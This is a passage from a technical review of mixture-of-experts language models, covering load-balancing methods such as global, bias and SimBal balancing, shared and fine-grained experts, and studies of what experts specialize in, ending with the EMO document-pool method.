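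The clustered baseline complicates the claim further, because its gap in the second layer was twice that of the competitive network. Rossigneux and Haroun object that the baseline's modules were very uneven. One owned 69 classes in the second layer and 86 in the third, whereas each competitive module owned between 23 and 28. The more even division is a real advantage of competition, and it helps to explain the baseline's low mutual information, since a module that wins for nearly every class provides little information about the class. But particular classes still depended on particular modules in the baseline, where each of the four modules in the third layer had a gap of at least 16 points. The combined gap is lower only because the largest module dominates the average for the modules' own classes and the three small ones dominate the average for other classes.

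Competition therefore reliably produced balanced modules that could replace the whole layer, and which modules were used depended on the class. The evidence that competition also made classes depend more on their own modules comes from only one layer of one network.

### Larger networks and more layers

About 58% accuracy is modest for ImageNet-100, and a network that often confuses classes may divide them differently from a more accurate one. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore tested two stronger architectures with four modules. ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, reached 76.88% accuracy with competition and 76.12% without, and the mutual information was 1.065. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, competition in one layer lowered accuracy from 80.66% to 80.26%, while competition in another raised it from 80.30% to 80.70%. Mutual information was above 1.1 in both layers.

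These values are much closer to the maximum of 1.39 than those of the small network. However, an earlier draft by Rossigneux and Haroun gave a weaker result for ResNet-18, with mutual information of 0.55 and 69.1% accuracy instead of 70.1%. Both networks improved by at least six points between versions, so the training setup must have changed, and the degree of specialization seems to depend on it. Rossigneux and Haroun did not repeat the ablation test on either architecture.

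Most of the experiments divide a single layer into modules, and none divides more than three layers. In one network with four modules in the second hidden layer and eight in the third, classes that shared a module in the second layer tended to share one in the third. The pattern looked similar when each module could connect to only two modules in the next layer. This suggests that chains of specialized modules can form without fixed wiring, but the experimenters compared the patterns only by eye and did not test whether a chain could perform its task by itself.

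## Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model saves computation by selecting experts before computing their responses. When groups of units instead compete by the strength of their activity, the whole layer has to compute its response before one group can win. An MoE model's active units also form complete blocks, which graphics processors handle much faster than scattered zeros. Competitive language models therefore mostly use this form of sparsity. But their designers want all the experts to receive similar amounts of work, and the rule that ensures this can keep the experts from specializing.

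### From router scores to an output

In a transformer, an MoE layer replaces a feed-forward block. It processes each token in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's activity, x, by a matrix of learned weights, R, which gives one score per expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest probabilities.
4. Only these experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

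y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x)

Suppose that four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k = 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models first rescale these two weights to add up to 1. The router is tiny compared with the experts. It contains 0.018% of the parameters in the larger of the two models that Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) trained for *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*.

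### How a few experts take over

A router can collapse in the same way as a layer of competing modules. An expert that happens to get slightly higher scores at the start processes more tokens and improves faster, so training raises its scores further. When Omi and colleagues trained models without balancing, some of the 32 experts received none of the 77 million tokens in the validation set.

This collapse wastes the parameters of the unused experts. It also slows computation, because large models place their experts on different processors and each layer has to wait for the busiest one. If eight processors hold one expert each and one expert receives half of the tokens, the layer takes about four times as long as it would if the tokens were split equally.

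### What the balancing loss rewards

The usual remedy is to add another term to the training loss, multiplied by a small coefficient:

Balancing loss = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the same batch. Since fᵢ comes from counting tokens, it has no useful gradient, and training can only lower the loss by changing Pᵢ. The gradient of the loss with respect to Pᵢ is N·fᵢ, so training pushes down the busiest expert's probability most strongly.

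The table shows the loss for four experts when each token goes to one expert with certainty.

| Batch | Routing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only code | All tokens go to one expert | 4 |
| Only code | Each expert gets a quarter of the tokens | 1 |
| Four equally common domains | Each domain has its own expert | 1 |

In the first row, f and P are both 1 for one expert and 0 for the others, so the loss is 4 × 1 = 4. In the other two rows, they are both 1/4 for every expert, so the loss is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. Sending all code to one expert therefore produces the worst possible loss in a batch made only of code, even though it is part of a perfectly balanced arrangement in the mixed batch. If training instead calculated the loss separately for each of the four domains and averaged the results, the loss for that arrangement would be 4. Whether the balancing loss opposes this kind of specialization therefore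 depends on which tokens f and P are averaged over.

Experts could still specialize to some extent even if the load were balanced over batches containing only code. One expert could process numbers and another punctuation, as long as every batch contained enough of each. Balancing over small batches mainly discourages experts from specializing in whole domains or topics, because these are unevenly distributed across batches.

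The loss is also an imperfect measure of balance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that if the router gives every expert the same average probability, the loss is 1 however unevenly the tokens are distributed. Uneven routing can even give a loss below 1, so balanced routing does not minimize the loss, as *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes. For example, suppose that 60% of tokens go to expert A by a narrow margin, 0.51 to 0.49, and the other 40% go to expert B with certainty. The average probability P is then about 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, and the loss is 0.92.

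### Small batches and whole batches

Training a large model splits each batch across many processors, and each processor handles only a few sequences of text at a time. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software calculated the balancing loss on each processor separately and then averaged the results. The few sequences on a processor often come from one domain, so in practice this required experts to share each domain's tokens equally.

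Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, instead combined the counts from all processors before calculating the loss. Each processor sends only one number per expert. If the batch is too large to process at once, they keep a running count over several rounds. They compared the two methods in models where each token used four of 64 or 160 experts, plus four that were always active. The table shows the results of balancing over few and many sequences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

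| Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Sequences per calculation | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 41.6% → 43.5% | 13.6% → 15.3% |
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 49.0% → 49.8% | 21.3% → 25.4% |
| 15 / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0% → 60.8% | 48.1% → 54.3% |
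| 43 / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0% → 57.3% | 42.1% → 46.3% |

(The last row also uses the running count, so its true scope is larger than 128.)

Perplexity is the more reliable measure here. In the second setting, GSM8K accuracy was higher when balancing covered 128 sequences (28.8%) than when it covered 512, although perplexity was slightly worse. Balancing over more sequences improves perplexity modestly but consistently, and it adds little overhead. With locally balanced routing, using six experts per token instead of four helped less than extending the balancing calculation from two sequences to eight.

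Balancing over the whole batch uses more tokens than local balancing, as well as more varied ones, and the larger sample alone might give a less noisy estimate of each expert's load. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues used a random sample from the whole batch, with no more tokens than one processor holds. In the first setting, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, compared with 8.038 from using all the tokens and 8.167 from local balancing. The variety of the tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

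Weakening the local loss did not help as much as widening its scope, with a best perplexity of 8.154 across three strengths. A model that switched to global balancing a tenth of the way through training gained only about half as much as one that used it from the start, which suggests that routing becomes fixed early.

Global balancing also changed which experts processed which text. With local balancing, the model selected experts about equally often for English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 for code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 for mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with the most-used experts for code. These frequencies show that the router sends different domains to different experts, but not that those experts process them differently, and Qiu and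 colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specialization more rigorously. The lower perplexity doesn't prove that specialization improves prediction either, since a looser balancing rule interferes less with the main objective whatever the experts learn.

Training the largest model took 5.8% longer per step, mostly because work was divided unevenly among processors within each round. Adding a very weak local loss reduced the delay to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

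Later work has extended the idea. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) aims to balance expert use over the entire data distribution, so that the estimate doesn't depend on a single batch. *EMO* (2026), a method that restricts each document to a common pool of experts, needed global balancing to train stably.

### Balancing with a bias

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposes a method that adds nothing to the training loss. Each expert has a bias, bᵢ, which the layer adds to its score when selecting the top k. After every batch, a simple rule adjusts the biases:

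bᵢ ← bᵢ + γ · sign(average load − load of expert i)

After each batch, an overloaded expert's bias falls by γ and an underused expert's bias rises by γ. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weights in the sum still come from the original scores. Suppose k = 1 and a token has a score of 2 for expert A, which is overloaded, and 1 for expert B, which is underused. With γ = 0.001, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per batch and closes after 500 batches, and the token then goes to B.

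Bias balancing avoids a second gradient that competes with the main one, but it still diverts tokens from their highest-scoring experts, so the number of sequences over which load is balanced also matters. In the smallest model that Qiu and colleagues tested, increasing this number from 4 to 512 lowered perplexity with bias balancing from 8.52 to 8.08. With 512 sequences, the balancing loss gave 8.04, so the choice of method made much less difference than the number of sequences.

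The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted the bias method for its main models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes monitoring each expert's load over the whole batch and reports that the method performed better than balancing purely with a loss. The model also has a balancing loss within each sequence, but only to prevent extreme imbalance. Teng, Li and Wen (2026) found the opposite in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, bias balancing averaged 64.3% on seven tests, compared with 66.3% for the standard loss. The gap was larger in a model with 746 million parameters. Both methods were baselines for a new one, so their settings may not have been ideal, but the bias method is evidently not better in every setup.

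### Routers with perpendicular directions

Omi and colleagues argue that the standard loss causes redundancy. When the router gives several experts nearly equal probabilities, a small change in a token's activity can send it to a different one. Several experts then see similar tokens and learn the same things. The proposed remedy, SimBal, penalizes the router's weights and ignores how busy the experts are:

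SimBal loss = ‖RᵀR − I‖₁

Each expert's score measures the token's activity along one column of R. The loss is zero when the columns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. No expert can then be chosen just because its column is longer, and no two experts have nearly identical scores for every token.

Omi and colleagues describe this as preserving the similarity between tokens, but it can only partly do so. Their larger model has 1,536 activity values per token and 32 experts, so the scores reflect only 32 of 1,536 directions. Two tokens that differ only in the remaining directions get the same scores. The loss also doesn't guarantee balance, because it doesn't depend on the tokens. If most tokens pointed in one expert's direction, that expert would still receive them. In practice, all the experts stayed in use in both models.

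SimBal reached the final loss of ordinary balancing with about 36% fewer tokens, 50 billion instead of 78.6 billion in the larger model. After the same amount of training, its perplexity was 8.30, compared with 8.52 for ordinary balancing. To measure redundancy, Omi and colleagues gave the same tokens to all the experts and calculated the average cosine similarity of their outputs, which is 1 for outputs in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the layer with the lowest value, the average was 0.0241 with ordinary balancing and 0.0028 with SimBal. Outputs in that layer were almost perpendicular even with ordinary balancing, so this large relative drop is weak evidence that redundancy had been a serious problem.

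They also compared SimBal with bias balancing in their smaller model, which has 627 million parameters. The last column of the table gives the average share of experts that received at least one token in a sequence.

| Balancing method | Perplexity | Experts used per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 14.09 | 100% |
| SimBal | 13.69 | 100% |
| Bias | 13.71 | 51% |
| Bias and standard loss | 14.15 | 99.7% |
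| Bias, with sigmoid scores | 13.62 | 38% |

(A sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others.)

SimBal clearly outperforms the standard loss, but bias balancing does nearly as well, and with sigmoid scores it does slightly better. Omi and colleagues mention combining counts across processors but report no results for it, so SimBal's advantage over a globally balanced loss is unknown. The results agree with Qiu and colleagues' finding that pressure to use all the experts within small pieces of text makes prediction worse. The fourth row doesn't show that DeepSeek's combination of the two methods is a mistake, since DeepSeek uses only a slight loss within sequences.

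### Shared experts and smaller experts

Some knowledge, such as basic grammar, is useful for almost every token. If each token goes to only a few experts, every expert may have to learn this knowledge. A shared expert, which processes every token, can hold it and leave the others free to specialize. Designers also split experts into smaller ones and select more of them for each token, which allows more combinations with the same computation per token. Choosing 2 of 16 experts gives 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, choosing 8 of 64 gives about 4.4 billion.

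Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, tested the effects of using shared experts and of splitting experts into smaller ones in a study of more than 300 models at Ant Group. Models with no shared expert usually did slightly worse than models with a few, and they recommend a single one for large models. Splitting experts lowered the loss up to a point and then raised it. The best expert width was about a sixth of the width of the model's token vectors. When routing was poorly balanced, larger experts worked better, so the benefit of small experts depends partly on how well the router can use them.

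Current models differ on shared experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 8 of 128 small experts and has no shared expert. It relies on global balancing to let some ordinary experts take on common knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps shared experts, small experts, bias balancing and a slight balancing loss within sequences. In its first few layers, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts by the token's identity, regardless of context. This produces specialization without learned routing, and its use in early layers fits the earlier finding that these layers are the least suited to dividing images by content.

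According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the two main modern load-balancing strategies are global balancing and bias balancing, and both produce significant specialization by domain. Models that balance within small batches are therefore a poor guide to how much experts in newer models specialize.

### Adding pressure to specialize

Some methods go beyond removing obstacles to specialization and reward it, by adding a loss term that makes the experts differ. For example, the term may push their outputs or weights towards perpendicular directions. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that experts can differ in this way while their load is perfectly balanced, since balance limits how much each expert is used and the added term affects what it learns. The proof constructs such an arrangement but doesn't show that training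 will find one.

Other methods act on the router's confidence. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, divide the experts into groups, typically one per processor, and add two terms to the ordinary balancing loss:

λ₁ · (sum of squared probabilities of the selected experts) − λ₂ · (sum of squared probabilities of all experts)

The first term spreads the weight more evenly over the selected experts and so over the groups. The second rewards variance in the router's probabilities, which means clearly preferring some experts to others. This resembles the combination of confidence and balance that kept competing groups of units from collapsing. But if λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the two terms cancel for the selected experts, so the result must depend on the relative sizes of λ₁ and λ₂. Molodtsov and colleagues report that a model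 with 7 billion parameters, trained on 58 billion tokens, had 5.6% lower perplexity and 40% better balance than OLMoE, an open model of the same size.

Experts that do equal work can still differ in competence. Teng and colleagues give extra weight in training to experts whose tokens have a high prediction loss. In their larger model, this raised the average test score from 66.3% to 67.7%. When they sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the loss increased by 4.3% less than with ordinary training. The mutual information between domain and expert also rose, so the experts remained different from one another even as the weaker ones improved.

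### Loss as the active fraction falls

The number of experts can grow without increasing the computation per token, as long as k and the size of each expert stay the same. Tian and colleagues used this to vary the active fraction from 100% down to 0.8%. At every computing budget they tested, the lowest fraction gave the lowest loss, although each further reduction helped less. They then trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and compared it with a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. After training on the same trillion tokens, the sparse model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the computation.

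These studies measure how well models predict, which provides only some indirect evidence about specialization. Adding experts lowers the loss, which would not happen if all the experts were copies of one another, so they must learn at least partly different things. They need not divide the work into subtasks that a person would recognize.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, also found that sparser models reach a lower loss for the same training computation. When they fixed the total number of parameters, however, one level of sparsity was best, because a small model with very few active parameters has too little computation per token. The best level rose with the size of the model. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) likewise recommends using as many parameters as memory allows, but dividing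 them among fewer experts and activating more of those experts. More sparsity therefore helps mainly when there is enough memory to store more parameters.

Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss. They suggest that such tasks need more computation per token. In their experiments, writing out intermediate steps helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

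Hardware also limits how much sparsity is useful. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion parameters at Amazon. For a fixed number of calculations, the predicted loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity they considered, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. But very sparse models use processors less efficiently, partly because they spend more time moving tokens between processors. When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the hardware and training time at four machines for five days, the best sparsity was below the maximum, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than at the maximum. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, two large released models that Li describes, use 8 of 384 and 4 of 128 experts per token, or about 2% and 3%. Both are very sparse, but less so than the most extreme case Tian and colleagues tested.

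The advantage may also shrink when training text is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models overfit more to repeated data. The models it compares have up to about nine times as many parameters as they use per token. Extra experts add trainable weights without adding computation, and these weights probably let a model memorize more of the repeated text.

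## What trained experts specialize in, and whether subsets of them work alone

The experts in an MoE model learn at least partly different things, but the prediction loss doesn't show how they specialize. They could specialize by subject, by kind of word, or in narrow tasks such as closing brackets. Researchers have reported all three, sometimes for the same model. Their findings differ partly because some measured which experts the router selects, while others measured how much each expert contributes, what its neurons respond to, or whether a few experts can work without the rest.

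### Subjects and kinds of word

A common measure of an expert's specialization in a subject is the share of the subject's tokens for which the router selects that expert. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) takes this measure from OLMoE's developers and applies it to DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64 experts for each token, so the average share is 9.4%. An expert that processed 30% of French tokens would count as specialized in French.

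Results from 2024 differed between models. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), the developers of OLMoE found that their model used markedly different experts for different subjects, while Mixtral's experts showed little specialization. They suggest that Mixtral's experts probably started as copies of one ordinary network. Later papers disagree about what the OLMoE results show. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites them as evidence of specialization by subject, whereas *EMO* cites them as evidence that experts respond to surface features such as prepositions and punctuation.

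The same expert can be correctly described as specializing in certain tokens or in a subject, because token frequencies differ between subjects. Suppose that semicolons make up 5% of the tokens in code and 0.5% of those in novels. An expert that handles only semicolons then processes a ten times larger share of code than of novels, so it looks like a programming expert.

Wang and colleagues found that routing in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b depends on context as well as the token. In the first layer, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. OpenMoE's developers had earlier found that routing in their model, from 2024, hardly depended on context. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to insufficient training.

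### A few experts used for everything

Another possibility is that a few experts receive most of the routing weight on every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such a group a standing committee in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and ranked the experts in three models by their average routing weight for each domain. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of top-ranked experts on both lists by the number on either list. This overlap averaged about 0.87 in all three models. For comparison, two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78.

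However, they normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice prompt, this token usually belongs to a fixed phrase that asks for the answer, so similar routing is unsurprising. The same models might still use different experts for the words of a law question and a physics question. In a qualitative analysis, the committee seemed to handle syntax and reasoning structure, while experts outside it handled subject knowledge.

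Chaudhari and colleagues also found that a very small number of experts handled over half of the routing decisions in DeepSeekMoE. When they kept only the highest-weighted expert for each token instead of all six, perplexity rose by about 5%. This suggests that the other five contribute little, although the model's two shared experts still process every token. The cosine similarity between the layer's output with one expert and its output with six was as high as 0.95. This figure is less informative, because both outputs include the same residual stream, which makes them similar whatever the experts add. The highest-weighted expert can change from token to token, so these results don't show that the same expert would be enough for every subject.

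### The geometry argument

Wang and colleagues argue that selective routing reflects how a model arranges its representations and need not indicate expertise. The router multiplies a token's activity x by a matrix R, so two tokens with similar activity must get similar scores:

‖Rx − Rx′‖ ≤ ‖R‖ · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any difference. The paper's own bound is tighter because it depends mainly on the directions in which the data vary most. If the activity for legal text differs from the activity for code, the router will tend to send the two texts to different experts. In five models, sequences with more similar activity used more similar experts. Activity was less similar between ordinary web text and mathematical text than between sequences from the same source, which could explain why some experts appear to specialize in subjects.

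The inequality and measurements in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* support the claim that similar activity is sufficient for similar expert use. They don't support the abstract's other claim, that similar activity is necessary, because tokens with very different activity sometimes got similar scores. This happens when the tokens differ in directions that don't affect the router's scores.

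The same reasoning may explain why balancing over small batches does harm. Suppose each token in a batch has activity μ + ξ, where μ is the same for all tokens and ξ differs for each. If μ raised one expert's score more than the others', that expert would receive too many tokens, so balancing pushes the router to ignore μ. In a batch of only code, μ includes whatever marks the tokens as code, so the router learns to ignore the information it would need to send code to dedicated experts. The proof uses a simplified loss, and the evidence from trained models is only suggestive. The router suppressed the common direction in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss. Trinity-Mini, trained without one, showed no sign of this, but the two models also used different optimizers.

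The geometry argument explains how a router chooses, but it is weak evidence against expertise. Training shapes the representations and the experts together, so legal text may occupy its own region partly because some experts process it differently. Experts can also be specialized when the router assigns inputs by similarity, just as doctors can be specialists when a receptionist assigns patients by symptoms.

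Wang and colleagues also give three examples in which expert use is hard to interpret:

- They ran solutions to 30 competition problems in mathematics, written by 60 models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem by different models had an overlap of about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The writer therefore affects routing about as much as the problem does. But all the texts were mathematical, so this doesn't count against specialization by subject.
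- In Ling-mini, pairs of related prompts used nearly identical experts while the model read them. Expert use then diverged for some pairs as the model wrote its answers, and the prompt did not predict which.
- In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially once the text included answers.

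The third result seems to depend partly on the model's chat format, since removing the format reduced the similarity. A different model, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, showed no comparable effect. Measuring specialization on prompts alone can mislead researchers about which experts a model needs.

### Neurons and narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues studied the neurons inside experts rather than the router. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from the activity of k neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a classifier that uses only one should do poorly. Across 12 models, classifiers did better with neurons from experts than with neurons from dense models. The difference was largest at k = 1, where the scores for experts were often nearly perfect. OLMoE also scored higher than a dense model with about the same total number of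 parameters, so total size doesn't explain the result.

The test favours the experts in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens it received, which the router had already sorted. They also reported the best layer for each concept and, for an MoE model, the best expert in that layer. An OLMoE layer has 64 experts, so the search covered many more candidates. The advantage may be real, but these choices probably exaggerate it.

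Neurons were easiest to interpret in the models that used the smallest fraction of their experts per token. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, had neurons that were harder to interpret than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. This agrees with the idea that sparse routing reduces the sharing of neurons, although the models also differ in training data and size.

To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues collected the 20 passages in which each expert added the largest vector to the residual stream. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert, and a second model used the label to pick out passages on which the expert was active. Most labels scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closed LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and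 colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than specializing in subjects or simply processing words.

They then wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The matching expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select it at all on sentences written for other experts. This test is better evidence than the labels alone, but an expert can contribute strongly to a word that the model would have predicted without it. The labels also describe only the strongest responses, the same weakness that made Elhage and colleagues doubt their evaluation of single neurons.

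Another argument that experts specialize in narrow tasks is weaker. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters. But merging clusters cannot raise this kind of score, so finer divisions have an advantage whatever the experts do.

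### Contributions to features

The router's choice also doesn't determine how much an expert contributes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each autoencoder finds about a million features in a layer's output. Since that output is a weighted sum, the strength of an active feature splits exactly into contributions from the experts:

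fᵢ = Σ pⱼ(wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, pⱼ is its routing weight, wᵢ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect feature i, and bᵢ is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues calculated each expert's share from positive contributions only. If three experts contribute 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. An expert dominates a feature if its share, averaged over a large body of text, is at least 20%.

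In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of it on average, although the highest routing weight averaged only 23%. More than half of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert. A language model judged whether features belonged to an expert's apparent specialty. The next table compares the share that did among the expert's own features with the share among other experts' features.

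| Specialty | Features of this expert | Features of other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web code | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Not all experts had such clear specialties. One combined algorithms with exercise and health. When the language model sorted all 128 experts in the layer into domains, 28 belonged to computing and 20 to mathematics and reasoning, while 36 dealt with punctuation, language, names and similar matters. A single layer can therefore contain both experts in subjects and experts in the form of text, which may explain why earlier studies found evidence for each. These results come from one model, and sparse autoencoders reconstruct a layer's output imperfectly.

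### Several specialties in one expert

The expert for algorithms and exercise is an example of what *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls superposed specialization. The paper argues that experts, like units, can combine unrelated specialties because topics that rarely occur together seldom interfere. Balancing over small batches adds to the effect by spreading each topic over many experts, so that each expert receives parts of many topics.

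To test this, they found the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would be selected, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They expected all 20 features of an expert with one coherent specialty to fall into a single cluster. The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 16.6 for random features, so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having a single topic. But expecting one cluster is too strict, because geometry, algebra and statistics might each have their own cluster, and an expert in mathematics would then occupy several.

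In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the competing accounts by looking at neurons across all the experts in a layer. They score a neuron's importance for a domain by combining its activity, its expert's routing weight and the size of its output weights, then select the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. In six models, the sets from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74%, while sets from different domains overlapped by 15 to 24%. Two random sets would overlap by about 6%.

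Consistent routing could produce some of this agreement, since two samples that use the same experts will also tend to select neurons from them. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap there would be if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but the neurons were chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so there is also specialization within the experts.

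For each domain, 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone. The router also tended to send more of that domain's text to these experts, although they contained neurons for other domains too. This tendency varied greatly between models. The experts received an extra 26 percentage points of their own domain's routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only about 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

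### Why working alone is a stricter test

A model can route a domain's tokens mostly to a small group of experts and still need nearly all its experts for that domain. Suppose that 32 of a layer's 128 experts receive 90% of the selections for mathematical text. If each token selects eight experts independently, all eight belong to this group for only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of tokens. Across 16 such layers, almost every token would select at least one expert outside the group, so removing the other 96 experts from each layer would disturb nearly every prediction. The remaining experts would also have to handle commas, names and ordinary grammar, which the model may have assigned to the removed experts.

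*Beyond Parameter Count* (2024) defines experts as specialized if, for any given input, a small subset of them can predict the correct label when the others output zero. A stricter test requires the same subset to work for every input in a domain. Such tests are necessary because modules can be selective and still depend on one another, as they do in Rossigneux and Haroun's control network.

### One pool of experts for each document

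The researchers behind *EMO*, at Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, trained a model to pass the stricter test. They assumed that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. In each layer, the router first averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document and selects the d experts with the highest averages:

Pool = Top_d((1/T) Σ pₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the document, and pₜ is the list of probabilities for token t. The router then sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and picks each token's experts from the pool. The method requires document boundaries but no subject labels.

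Suppose a document's pool contains experts A and B, and a comma has probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. An ordinary router that selects one expert would send the comma to C. The new router rescales the probabilities for A and B to 0.67 and 0.33 and sends the comma to A. Expert A therefore has to learn to process commas in this kind of document, which makes the pool less dependent on experts outside it.

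A fixed pool size worked well in training, but the model then did poorly with subsets of any other size. The researchers therefore draw the pool size, d, uniformly at random from 8 to 127 for each document. Only about a fifth of documents have a pool of 32 or fewer experts, so most of the training is only fairly loosely restricted. Balancing also has to be global, because balancing over a few documents would work against the pools.

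EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and uses eight per token. EMO was trained on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate. A standard MoE model with the same architecture and training data serves as a comparison.

### The accuracy of the full model

The abstract claims that the full model matches the standard one, but the detailed results are slightly less favourable. The table gives accuracy or average scores in percent, including scores from a shorter run.

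| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion | Standard, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five generative tests | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO is better on MMLU and worse on the other four in both runs. In the longer run, the standard model is about 1 point better on average. Any one of these differences might be due to chance, but the repeated pattern suggests that document pools slightly reduce performance, with one of the clearest losses in generating answers. The full model is still much better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, which scored 33.0% on MMLU in the shorter run.

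### Keeping a quarter of the experts

To build a subset for a domain, the researchers ran a few examples through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability and kept only the highest-ranked. As few as five examples were enough. They tested the subsets on 16 domains from MMLU, 13 from MMLU-Pro and the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Experts kept | EMO's loss of accuracy | Standard model's loss |
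|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss would leave the standard model only slightly above chance, whereas a 3-point loss removes about a sixth of EMO's advantage over guessing. EMO's subsets also did better than dense models with the same number of active parameters, even with 6.2% of the experts. After further training on GSM8K, a subset with 12.5% of the experts performed as well as the full model.

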